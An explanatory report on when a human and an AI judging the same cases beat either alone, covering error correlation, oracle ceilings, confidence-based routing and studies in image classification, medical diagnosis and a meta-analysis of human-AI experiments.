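# When a human and an AI together judge better than either alone, and why their errors must differ

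## What it takes for a team to beat both its members

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system judging the same cases are more accurate together than either is alone. The cases might be X-rays, loan applications, photographs of birds or another AI's answers. Researchers in human-computer interaction and decision research developed the idea. AI safety researchers have since taken it up because they want to know whether human reviewers still add anything once an AI reviewer scores higher than they do.

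People pair a human with an AI in the hope that the two will make mistakes on different cases. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, give two reasons to expect this. One member may have information that the other lacks, as when a radiologist can talk to the patient and the AI has only the scan. Or both may have the same information and process it differently. Either way, there will be cases that one member gets wrong and the other gets right. Whether the team can use those cases to score better than both its members is a separate question, and much of the answer is arithmetic.

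### Beating the human, and beating the better member

To achieve complementarity, a team must beat its better member, the one who is more accurate when working alone. Hemmer and colleagues require the team's loss, which can be any measure of error, to be strictly below the smaller of its members' losses. Augmentation is easier to achieve because the team only has to beat the human. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a review of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) stress the distinction, though they call complementarity "synergy".

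A team can do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI, as one of two experiments by the same researchers shows. Both experiments used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. Seeing the prediction raised people's score by 14 points, but left it below the AI's. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%, better than either alone.

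A team can easily beat its weaker member without beating its stronger one. In the example used from here on, the AI is right 80% of the time and the human 70%. If the human simply copies the AI, the team scores 80%, which counts as ten points of augmentation even though the human has contributed nothing. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes the same of many published successes and asks why, legal and ethical reasons aside, such a human should be in the process at all. If the human instead flips a coin whenever the two disagree, the team scores 75%, the average of its members' scores.

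Most of the experiments so far fit this pattern, at least on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. Teams scored 0.53 standard deviations above humans alone and 0.35 below the better member. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments did not report how the AI performed alone. Without that result, a finding that an AI tool "improved human performance" doesn't show whether the team beat the AI.

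### The four-way table

We can see what a team could achieve at best by sorting the cases by who gets them right when working alone: both members, only the human, only the AI, or neither. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which is about checking AI outputs, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) call the share of cases where only the human is right the "opportunity" and the share where only the AI is right the "risk".

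The oracle ceiling is the accuracy limit set by an imaginary chooser who picks a right answer whenever either member has one. No real chooser could do this without already knowing the answers. The imaginary chooser fails only where both members fail, so the ceiling equals 100% minus the both-wrong share. It also equals the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, or the human's accuracy plus the risk.

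The most a team can gain over its better member is the smaller of the opportunity (the share of cases where only the human is right) and the risk (the share where only the AI is right). The team can add at most the opportunity if the AI is the better member, and at most the risk if the human is. Both members' accuracies include the cases where both are right, so the AI is more accurate exactly when the risk is larger than the opportunity.

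Suppose first that the members of the 80/70 pair err independently, so the human is right 70% of the time whether or not the AI is right. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of cases. The opportunity, where only the human is right, is 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. The risk, where only the AI is right, is 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%. Both are wrong on the remaining 6%, so the ceiling is 94%, 14 points above the AI alone.

Independence is a generous assumption, though. Some scans are blurred for everybody, and some questions mislead people and machines alike. The usual measure of this is the phi coefficient (φ), which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two right-or-wrong outcomes. It is 0 when the two members fail independently and positive when they tend to fail together. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, write out how φ fixes the both-wrong share once the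 two accuracies are known. For the example pair it comes to

both wrong = 0.2 × 0.3 + φ × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.06 + 0.183 φ.

The other cells follow by subtraction. With φ = 0.5, the both-wrong share rises from 6% to about 15.2%, so the opportunity and the risk each fall by about 9.2 percentage points.

| AI 80%, human 70% | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ ≈ 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 65.2% | 70% |
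| Only the human right (opportunity) | 14% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Only the AI right (risk) | 24% | 14.8% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 15.2% | 20% |
| Oracle ceiling | 94% | 84.8% | 80% |

In the last column the opportunity has gone. The human is now wrong on every case that the AI gets wrong, and on another 10% besides, so no rule for choosing between them can beat the AI. This happens at a φ of about 0.76, well short of 1. For this pair φ cannot go any higher, because two judges can fail on exactly the same cases only if they fail equally often. So a correlation of 0.7, which might sound as if it left a fair amount of independence to exploit, in fact leaves an opportunity of about 1.2%. (Correlation can also be negative. At φ ≈ −0.33 the two never fail together and the ceiling is 100%.)

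The same calculations work on real data. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave 952 test questions, ranging from graduate-level science to the detection of deception, to GPT-5-mini (a small OpenAI model) and to people recruited online, and took a majority vote on each side. Both sides were right on 390 questions, only the AI on 266, only the humans on 85, and neither on 211. The AI was therefore 68.9% accurate and the humans 49.9%, with an opportunity of 8.9%, a risk of 27.9% and a ceiling of 77.8%. By the formula in *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021), φ is the product of the two agreeing cells minus the product of the two split cells (390 × 211 − 266 × 85), all divided by the square root of the product of the four totals (AI right, AI wrong, humans right, humans wrong). Here φ is about 0.28.

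The ceiling applies only to a team that has to adopt one of its members' two answers. Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 imaginary cases, of which the AI gets 13 wrong and the human 15, including 5 that both get wrong. Picking the right member each time would correct 8 of the AI's 13 errors and leave the other 5. But if the two exchange their reasons, they may solve some of those 5. For example, a radiologist who suspected a malignant tumour and an AI that detected no cancer might work out together that the tumour is benign. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds the case of numerical estimates, where a team can average its members' figures.

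A team can also beat both its members by pooling the evidence behind their answers, without any conversation. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. The doctor and the AI use separate evidence, and each catches 70% of true cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy patients. Either alarm by itself means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which is too low to start treatment. Alarms from both raise the chance to 83.1%, which is high enough to treat.

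### Why differing errors are not enough

To reach the ceiling, a team would have to choose the correct answer whenever at least one member had it. No real team can do this, because it has to rely on some sign of whom to believe, and that sign will sometimes be wrong.

Let the AI's answer stand by default, and let some rule switch to the human's answer on certain cases. Switching makes no difference to accuracy where both members are right or both are wrong. It helps on opportunity cases and hurts on risk cases. If the rule switches on a fraction h of the opportunity cases and a fraction f of the risk cases, then

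team accuracy = AI accuracy + h × opportunity − f × risk.

The team beats the AI only if h/f is greater than risk/opportunity. For the 80/70 pair with independent errors, risk/opportunity is 24/14, or about 1.7, so the rule has to be more than 1.7 times as likely to switch when switching helps as when it hurts. When the errors are correlated at φ = 0.5, the ratio rises to 14.8/4.8, or about 3.1.

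Suppose the AI reports low confidence on 60% of the cases it gets wrong and on 30% of those it gets right, whether or not the human is right, and the team goes with the human whenever the AI's confidence is low. Then h is 0.6, f is 0.3, and their ratio is 2. If errors are independent, the team gains 8.4 points and loses 7.2, and so finishes at 81.2%. If φ = 0.5, the same rule with the same confidence gains 2.9 points and loses 4.4, and the team finishes about one and a half points below the AI. Nothing about the confidence signal has changed between the two. (Even this is probably a little kind to the rule. When errors correlate, the cases that the human gets wrong are harder than average for the AI as well, and its confidence may sag on them even when it is right, which would push f up.)

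Correlated errors therefore lower the best accuracy a team can reach, and the team also needs a more reliable signal to get close to it.

The second effect depends on the gap in accuracy between the members. Risk minus opportunity equals this gap, here ten points, whatever the correlation, so the break-even ratio is 1 + gap/opportunity. The ratio grows without limit as the opportunity shrinks towards zero. But if the members are equally accurate, the ratio is 1 at any correlation, and any signal better than chance yields some gain. In Xu and colleagues' table, φ is 0.28, well below 0.5, but the members are 19 points apart, so the break-even ratio is 266/85, again about 3.1.

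### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the most obvious sign of which team member to believe. Whether an AI's confidence is "well calibrated" is not quite the right question for choosing between the two members, though people often ask it.

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well a judge's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of its average confidence. The common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer carries more confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect separation.

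A judge can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the AI in the example attaches "80% sure" to every answer and the human attaches "70% sure" to every answer. Both are perfectly calibrated, but neither's confidence shows which of its answers are wrong. A rule that follows the more confident member will pick the AI every time and score 80%, even if their errors are independent and the ceiling is fourteen points higher. Now suppose the AI says "95% sure" whenever it is right and "90% sure" whenever it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, since none of its 90% answers is correct, but a team that noticed the pattern could reach the ceiling by switching to the human on exactly those answers.

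Calibration still helps when a rule compares the human's confidence with the AI's, because the two scales have to mean the same thing. Otherwise, the more overconfident member will win too often. Rescaling can fix that, but it can't make a judge's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it leaves the order of the judge's scores unchanged. Xu and colleagues rescaled both sides' confidence before comparing them, but the AI's confidence still looked much the same on its right and wrong answers. Routing by confidence added 0.4 of a possible 8.9 points to the AI's score.

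### Three measures of dependence

Researchers measure how alike two judges are in several ways, and a value of 0.4 does not mean the same thing in each. Even measures calculated directly from the four-way table differ, as *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) points out for groups of language models. The share of cases where exactly one judge is right and the share where both are wrong measure different things, and neither separates the opportunity from the risk. Among the table-based measures, "error correlation" below always means φ.

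Latent correlation is the correlation between two judges' hidden scores in a statistical model. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each judge has a hidden score for every possible answer, and that the judge's choice and confidence both arise from these scores. Latent correlation tends to be larger than φ for the same pair of judges. In the simplest case, where two judges are each right half the time and normally distributed hidden scores determine whether they are right, a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a φ of one third.

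With accuracies fixed, a higher φ always lowers the ceiling, but a higher latent correlation can help if one judge is much weaker than the other. Steyvers and colleagues show that this happens once the correlation exceeds the ratio of the weaker judge's signal to the stronger one's. The weaker judge is then useful mainly as a measure of the noise both share, which the model can subtract. Steyvers and colleagues also define complementarity differently, requiring a human-machine pair to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. A team can pass this test without beating its better member, and the reverse is also possible.

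Information overlap concerns the inputs to a judgement rather than its outcome. Amin and colleagues model the world as a pool of cues, some available to the human and some to the AI, and define overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. In their model, the more overlap there is, the less the AI can add. Outside the model, overlap is less closely tied to whether the two make the same errors. A radiologist and an AI that see only the same scan overlap completely, but they may still misjudge different patients because they read the scan differently.

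### Routing and assistance

A human and an AI can work as a team in two basic ways, routing and assistance, which *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) calls hybridization and rater assistance. In routing, the two judge separately and a rule picks whose answer to use in each case. A typical rule accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is above some threshold and uses the human's otherwise. In assistance, the human sees some AI output (an answer, an explanation, or perhaps only the evidence the AI found) and then gives the final judgement.

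Routing leaves the four-way table alone. The members have already answered, the cells are fixed, and everything turns on h and f.

In assistance, the human chooses, and the same formula applies if h is the share of opportunity cases where she keeps her own right answer and f is the share of risk cases where she keeps her own wrong one. Reasonable judgement on her part may not be enough for the team to beat the AI. Suppose that errors are independent, that she keeps half of her correct answers when the AI contradicts them, and that she gives way in 70% of the cases where the AI is right and she is wrong. The team then scores 79.8%, slightly below the AI alone.

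The formula is also incomplete here because the AI's output can change what the human thinks. She may solve a case that both would have got wrong, or abandon an answer that both had right. Over-reliance (accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong) moves cases from the opportunity cell into the both-wrong cell, so her final answers are more correlated with the AI's than her unaided answers were. To detect this, an experimenter needs unassisted judgements on the same cases as well as the final answers.

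Steyvers and colleagues argue that people and machines make different enough errors for their judgements to be worth combining, provided neither is much more accurate than the other. Vaccaro and colleagues report averages that support the more sceptical view that the better member should usually decide alone, but they treat the losses as a reason to look for better ways of combining judgements. Amin and colleagues attribute the problem to how people use advice, since in their model a person who weighed the AI's information correctly could never be worse off for having it.

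## The case for combining judgements whose errors differ

The idea that several fallible judges can beat one good judge is much older than AI. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about juries that settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If every juror is right with the same probability, above one half, and the jurors err independently, then a larger jury is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, a jury of three reaches the right verdict 78.4% of the time, and a jury of eleven does so about 92% of the time.

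The theorem depends heavily on jurors' judgements being independent, which is harder to achieve than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a secret ballot does not guarantee independence. Jurors who never speak to one another have still heard the same witnesses and sat in the same hot room, and these common causes push them towards the same mistakes. Applying the theorem separately to each set of circumstances would hold the common causes fixed, but would not always save it. In some circumstances, such as a trial with a lying witness who seems honest, most jurors do worse than a coin flip, so a bigger jury is more likely to be wrong.

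People who favour combining human and machine judgements argue that a radiologist and a neural network, even when they read the same scan, share fewer causes of error than two radiologists who trained at the same hospital. So a second opinion from a different kind of judge might be worth more than another opinion of the same kind, even if the new judge is somewhat less accurate.

Majority voting can't exploit this in a team of two, because two voters who disagree are simply tied. A pair needs weights.

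### Two estimates and their best weights

The weights are easiest to derive for numerical estimates. Suppose an AI and a human each estimate how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and neither guesses too high or too low on average. Let σ_A and σ_H be the typical sizes of their errors (the standard deviations), and let ρ be the correlation between the errors. If the team gives the human's estimate a weight w and the AI's a weight 1 − w, its average squared error is

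(1 − w)²σ_A² + w²σ_H² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Aσ_H.

Suppose the AI is the better estimator, and start from w = 0, where the AI decides alone. Shifting a little weight to the human changes the squared error at a rate of −2σ_A(σ_A − ρσ_H). The first term in the bracket is the saving from leaning less on the AI's own error. The second is the cost of the part of the human's error that runs in the same direction. The shift pays only if the saving is larger, which means

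ρ < σ_A/σ_H.

The worse estimate therefore earns a positive weight only if the correlation is below the ratio of the better error size to the worse one. Setting the slope of the squared error to zero gives the best weight on the human:

w = (σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_H) / (σ_A² + σ_H² − 2ρσ_Aσ_H).

With error sizes of 1 for the AI and 1.5 for the human, the ratio is 0.67.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the human | Team's error with the best weights | Team's error with a plain average |
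|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | −0.64 | 0.88 | 1.22 |

At a correlation of 0.3, adding an estimator whose typical error is 50% larger than the AI's still cuts the team's error by about 7%. At 0.67, there is no gain. The last column shows that a plain average is already slightly worse than the AI alone at a correlation of 0.3, so the team gains only if it knows roughly how accurate each member is.

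In the bottom row, the team improves again even though the errors are very alike, because the best weight on the human is now negative. If both members tend to overshoot together and the human overshoots by more, a human estimate well above the AI's suggests that the AI has overshot too, so the team should move its answer away from the human's. This is correct, but I would not want to rely on it, because a team that used the weights for a correlation of 0.9 when the true figure was 0.7 would have an error of about 1.18, which is worse than leaving the human out.

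Averaging also has a strength that choosing lacks. If the true stay is 10 days and the two estimates are 8 and 12, the average is exactly right, while even the imaginary chooser behind the oracle ceiling would be two days out. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves the general point. With numerical estimates and squared error, a weighted average can beat a chooser who takes the better estimate in every single case, and a rule that only selects one of the two answers never can. For yes-or-no questions answered with probabilities, Ferrario finds that no rule can beat that chooser if it always lands somewhere between the two members' probabilities. A rule has to be able to go beyond both, as when two weak alarms from separate evidence add up to a strong one. (The bar here is much higher than the better member's average score,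 so failing to clear it doesn't rule out complementarity.)

### The hidden-score model

In most human-AI tasks, the answer is a label rather than a number. Steyvers and colleagues extend the logic of weighting to labels by modelling how two judges arrive at their answers and their confidence.

A blurred photograph might show a bear, a boat or an oven. In the model, each judge has a hidden score for every possible label. The scores are drawn at random from bell curves, and the curve for the true label has a higher average than the curves for the wrong ones. The wider this gap is relative to the spread of the scores, the better the judge. The latent correlation is the correlation between the human's score for a label and the machine's. When it is positive, a photograph that gets an unusually high score for "bear" from the human tends to get a high one from the machine too.

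A function then converts the machine's scores into a probability for each label, which researchers can observe directly. People can't sensibly give a probability for every label, so in the model, the human picks one label at random, with higher-scoring labels more likely to be picked, and rates their confidence as low, medium or high according to that label's score. The researchers use images with known answers to estimate the abilities, the latent correlation and how people use the rating scale. For new images, they infer the most likely true label from the human's label and confidence rating and the machine's probabilities.

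Steyvers and colleagues also derive how accurate such a pair can be. With L possible labels,

accuracy = ∫ Φ(x)^(L−1) g(x − r) dx,

where g is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from it falls below x. The integral is the chance that the true label's combined score beats all L − 1 others. Everything about the pair enters through r, the strength of its combined signal. If s_H and s_M are the human's and the machine's own signals (the gap between true and wrong labels, measured in units of spread), then

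r = √[(s_H² + s_M² − 2ρs_Hs_M) / (1 − ρ²)].

When the two judges are equally able, each with signal s, their combined signal reduces to s × √(2/(1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If their errors are independent, the combined signal is about 1.41 times as strong as one judge's. This advantage shrinks as the correlation rises and vanishes only at a correlation of 1.

The algebra is the same as for the two estimates, with a judge's signal in place of one divided by the error size, so the turning point is also the same. The weaker judge adds nothing when the correlation equals the ratio of the weaker signal to the stronger. More correlation hurts below that ratio and helps above it, as it did in the bottom row for the two estimates.

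For a task with two labels, the formula gives these accuracies for the 80/70 pair from the previous section and for two judges who are both right 80% of the time:

| Latent correlation | 80% judge with 70% judge | Two 80% judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| 0.2 | 82.0% | 86.1% |
| 0.4 | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| 0.62 | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| 0.9 | 84.1% | 80.6% |

Even with independent errors, the 80/70 pair reaches only 83.9% accuracy, far below its oracle ceiling of 94%. The combiner can use only the judges' scores, and a judge with a weak signal often gives a wrong label a high score.

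No pair in the table does worse than its better member, and in this model none can. A combiner who knows the judges' abilities and their correlation can always give a useless judge no weight. In its strongest form, the argument for combining is that a second judge is worth having if it has any separate information, and changes nothing otherwise. But this assumes that the combiner has both judges' full sets of scores, which people do not supply, and knows exactly how those scores are related.

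### The image experiment

To test the model, Steyvers and colleagues took 1,200 photographs in 16 categories and distorted each at four levels of noise, making 4,800 images. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people, with at least six for every image, and ran five image-recognition networks on the same set. They also retrained each network on noisy images to four degrees, so that some versions were much worse than people and others were better.

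On some images, almost all the people were right and almost all the networks were wrong, or the reverse. All six people who saw certain distorted images of cars and cats named them correctly and with high confidence, while at most one of the five networks did. For certain images of birds and ovens, at least four networks were right and at most one person was, and all six people reported low confidence.

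People and networks had a good deal in common, but less than two people or two networks did. The latent correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. For judges who are each right half the time, latent correlations of 0.4 and 0.7 would correspond to φ values of about 0.26 and 0.49.

How much this helps depends on the comparison. Steyvers and colleagues require a mixed pair to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Within their model, this is harder than beating the better member alone, because a well-combined pair of similar judges is at least as good as either judge. This need not hold with real data, where a pair may be badly combined. With a latent correlation of 0.4, the 80/70 pair scores 80.7%, just above its better member. It still fails their test, because two 80% machines with a correlation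 of 0.7 would score 81.9%.

Across 320 comparisons, mixed pairs passed only within what Steyvers and colleagues call a relatively narrow band, where the person and the network were about equally accurate. They drew their predicted band with latent correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs and 0.71 for pairs of networks. By a rough calculation from those values, if a machine is right 80% of the time on a two-label task, the person would need to be right at least 73% of the time. If the errors of people and machines were completely unrelated, 64% would be enough. Their weakest network, AlexNet, did not always help a person more than a second person would have.

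Their result is useful to an organisation that already has one judge and is deciding which kind to add. A hospital with one radiologist, for example, may gain more from a slightly worse AI than from a second radiologist. The result is less useful to an organisation deciding whether to keep a human at all, which needs to know whether the pair beats the AI by enough to pay for the human's time.

The experiment also measured how much confidence contributed. When the combination used both sides' confidence and corrected for the labels each side tended to confuse, mixed pairs were right on 93.3% of images at the lowest noise level and 74.8% at the highest. Without any of this information, they were right on 89.5% and 63.6%. The networks' confidence contributed more than the people's. Dropping only the networks' probabilities lowered accuracy by 2.2 points at the lowest noise level and 4.7 at the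 highest, while dropping only the human ratings lowered it by 0.5 and 1.0. However, a network supplied sixteen probabilities per image and a person supplied one of three words, so this doesn't show that people know less about their own errors.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) names the same two ingredients, errors that differ and confidence that is higher when a judge is more likely to be right. It calls the second "calibration", though it is closer to what this report calls discrimination. The paper also argues that the hidden-score model takes a lot of computing and is hard to extend beyond two judges. These objections are practical and don't challenge the theory. A more serious limit is that the numbers come from distorted photographs and from networks that were already standard benchmarks in 2022. Measurements since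 2025, on language models and other tasks, are a better guide to how far errors differ now.

### A sharp threshold that does not hold

In the hidden-score model, the benefit of combining shrinks gradually as correlation rises. Guo and colleagues make a stronger claim, but the formulas behind it fail simple checks. They say that above a critical error correlation, measured as φ, no rule based on the two members' answers and confidence can beat the better member. If that were true, a team could measure φ to find out whether combining could help.

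Suppose two independent judges are each right 75% of the time. In the paper's framework, this accuracy corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.35, where sensitivity is the distance between the signals for the two possible answers. The formula for the best team accuracy is the better member's accuracy plus that member's error rate multiplied by a probability that depends on sensitivity and correlation. Here it gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.83, or about 96%. That is too high, because the rule described as optimal always adopts one judge's answer, and both judges are wrong in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of cases. The rule's accuracy therefore can't exceed the oracle ceiling of 93.75%.

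The formula does even worse when the judges are only guessing. Two independent coin-flippers have a sensitivity of zero, but the formula gives 75% for them.

The first example may show the source of the error. Pooling two independent signals of sensitivity 1.35 gives an accuracy of 83%, which is the probability inside the formula. The formula seems to add a share of this probability to one judge's accuracy, when the probability alone should have been the answer.

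The threshold has a similar problem. For two equally accurate judges, the paper puts it at roughly their accuracy, so two judges who are each 80% accurate could gain from combining their judgements only if φ were below 0.8. But the paper's fuller expression gives a threshold of 3.2 for the same pair, which would rule nothing out because no correlation can exceed 1. The paper also says that nearly perfect judges need a correlation near zero, although a threshold equal to their accuracy would be close to 1.

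Two equally accurate judges can gain from combining their judgements even when their errors are highly correlated. Guo and colleagues describe two radiologists, each 75% accurate, whose errors correlate at 0.8, and conclude that no confidence-based combination is likely to help them. But both would be right on 71.25% of cases, and only one would be right on another 7.5%. If the more confident radiologist were right in 60% of those split cases, the pair would score 75.75%, slightly better than either alone.

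Guo and colleagues do report data in support. Re-analysing the image experiment, they found an average gain of 4.2 points for pairs below their threshold and 0.3 points, not clearly different from zero, for pairs above it. That fits the ordinary expectation that gains shrink as errors become more alike, and it is no evidence of a cliff. Nothing later in this report depends on their threshold or their accuracy formula. (The expression for the both-wrong share in the previous section is standard algebra and is unaffected.)

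### Pooling doctors' and language models' diagnoses

The largest demonstration that combining human and AI judgements helps comes from medicine. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written case descriptions from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on cases with known answers. Physicians had submitted 40,762 diagnoses for these cases, each a single disease or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models and asked each model to list the five most probable diagnoses in order.

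No doctor saw a model's answer. The researchers formed the teams only in the analysis, by combining separate diagnoses with a fixed rule. A program first matched every free-text diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for one disease counted as the same answer. Each diagnosis then received points from every list that included it: the full weight of the doctor or model for first place, half for second, a third for third, and so on. The diagnosis with the most points ranked first on the team's list. The researchers learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested the result on the rest, repeating this with different splits. All doctors shared one weight because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

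Adding one physician improved the results of every model, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. Adding a model to one or more physicians helped in nearly all combinations, and even the weakest model, which was worse than the average physician, generally helped a little. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. The gains held in each of the five most common medical specialties.

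Zöller and colleagues attribute the gains to physicians and models making different kinds of errors. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, usually in first place. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

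These ranges fit together if the lowest rescue rate by physicians belongs to the strongest model. For that model and one physician, the four-way table is then roughly as follows: both list the right diagnosis in 41% of cases, only the physician in 10%, only the model in 25%, and neither in 24%. That makes φ about 0.3. Had the misses been independent, physicians would have named the right diagnosis in 51% of the cases that the model missed, the same as their overall rate. They managed 30%. So cases that were hard for the model were hard for doctors too, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a press summary of the study, goes too far in describing errors that "cancel each other out". The opportunity was still worth up to ten points. (Physicians could stop at one diagnosis while the models gave five, which probably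 makes the physicians' miss rate look worse than it would on equal terms.)

Errors can differ in a second way, which φ doesn't measure. When a physician and a model both put a wrong diagnosis first, they seldom chose the same one. Models agreed with each other more often than with physicians, especially when they were wrong. The medical vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, and only one or a few are right for a given case, so wrong answers scatter while a right answer collects points from several lists. This can't happen in a yes-or-no task, because two judges who are both wrong must have given the same answer.

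The scoring rule also limits which of the model's errors a lone physician can correct. In a team of two, a member's weight grows each time it alone is right, so the more accurate member ends up with the larger weight. Suppose the model's weight is 1 and the physician's is 0.6. If the physician ranks a diagnosis first and the model omits it, the diagnosis scores 0.6. It can take second place on the team's list but can't overtake the model's first choice, which scores 1. If the model had ranked the same diagnosis second, the diagnosis would score 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and could take first place. A single physician can therefore improve a stronger model's first answer only by promoting a diagnosis already on the model's list. Adding a diagnosis that the model missed improves the longer list, but moving it to the top takes several physicians.

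Five physicians together missed the correct diagnosis in 22% of cases, fewer than any single model did. The group named the correct diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases a model missed, while the models named it in only 17% to 32% of the cases the group missed. Some of the study's best results therefore reflect having more physicians as well as combining physicians with models.

Combining several models also made the list of diagnoses more likely to include the correct one, but not more likely to rank it first. *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the best single model listed the correct diagnosis in 65.0% of cases, and all five models together listed it in 71.8%. The five together ranked it first in 48.2% of cases, slightly below the best model's 48.7%. Adding physicians to the five-model group still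 improved its results.

The platform's editors choose cases partly for their teaching value, which may leave out routine and very rare cases. For this reason, Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they report as an upper bound on what to expect in a clinic. Two of them have a financial interest in the Human Diagnosis Project.

The age of the models matters more for the argument. The study tested Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B, all released before its first version appeared in June 2024. The 2025 journal paper used the same five. Even among these, adding a physician helped the best model least and the worst model most.

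## The case for letting the better member decide alone

People who hold this view accept that the weaker member of a team will sometimes be right when the stronger one is wrong, but they doubt that anyone can tell when. If an AI is more accurate than a person on yes-or-no questions, it is also right more often when the two disagree, so overriding it is more likely to be wrong than right unless the person has a good reason in that particular case. With independent errors, the 80/70 pair disagree on 38% of cases, and the AI is right in 63% of those. If φ is 0.5, they disagree on about 20% of cases, and the AI is right in three-quarters of them. A person who can't tell her good overrides from her bad ones will lose more right answers than she gains. People who hold this view would therefore find out who is more accurate and let that member decide every case.

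Psychologists were arguing about this long before modern AI. In 1954 Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of forecasting what people will do, such as whether a student will pass or a prisoner will reoffend. A trained clinician can weigh up the whole case, or a clerk can put a few facts into a formula. Meehl collected about twenty studies of both methods, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinician. Later reviews of many more studies reached much the same conclusion.

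Meehl also described the kind of case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone knows that the professor broke his leg this morning. Critics of human overrides accept that such cases occur, but they say that people who are free to overrule a formula think they have found one far too often.

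Most of these studies compared a clinician alone with a formula alone. They are good evidence about which was the better member, but weaker on what happens when a clinician sees the formula's answer before deciding. The experiments on people and AI test that more directly.

### What 106 experiments found

The main modern evidence for the view is the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched three research databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, then followed citations to and from the papers they kept. A paper qualified only if it reported how people, the AI and the two together performed, with enough detail to calculate how much people's scores varied. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons.

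The researchers put accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale using Hedges' g, which expresses each difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| | Comparisons | Team against better member | 95% interval | Team against human alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | +0.64 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 | +0.74 |
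| Human better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.65 | +0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 | +0.52 |

Human-AI teams did much better than people alone but somewhat worse than the better member alone. They did worse than the better member on decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number. On creation tasks, such as writing or making images, they did better, but that gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

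The results support letting the better member decide alone only when that member is the AI. When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. But when the person was better alone, adding the AI raised performance by almost as much, and that gain would have been lost if the better member had always decided alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the explanation may be simpler. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision, and people may lean towards their own answers. Suppose a person accepts the AI's contrary advice half the time when the advice is right and a fifth of the time when it is wrong. If she is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the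 team scores 82.2%, better than either alone. If the accuracies are swapped and she behaves the same way, the team scores 79.2%, slightly below the AI. She judges the advice equally well in both cases, but sticking to her own answer is a sensible default only when she is the better member.

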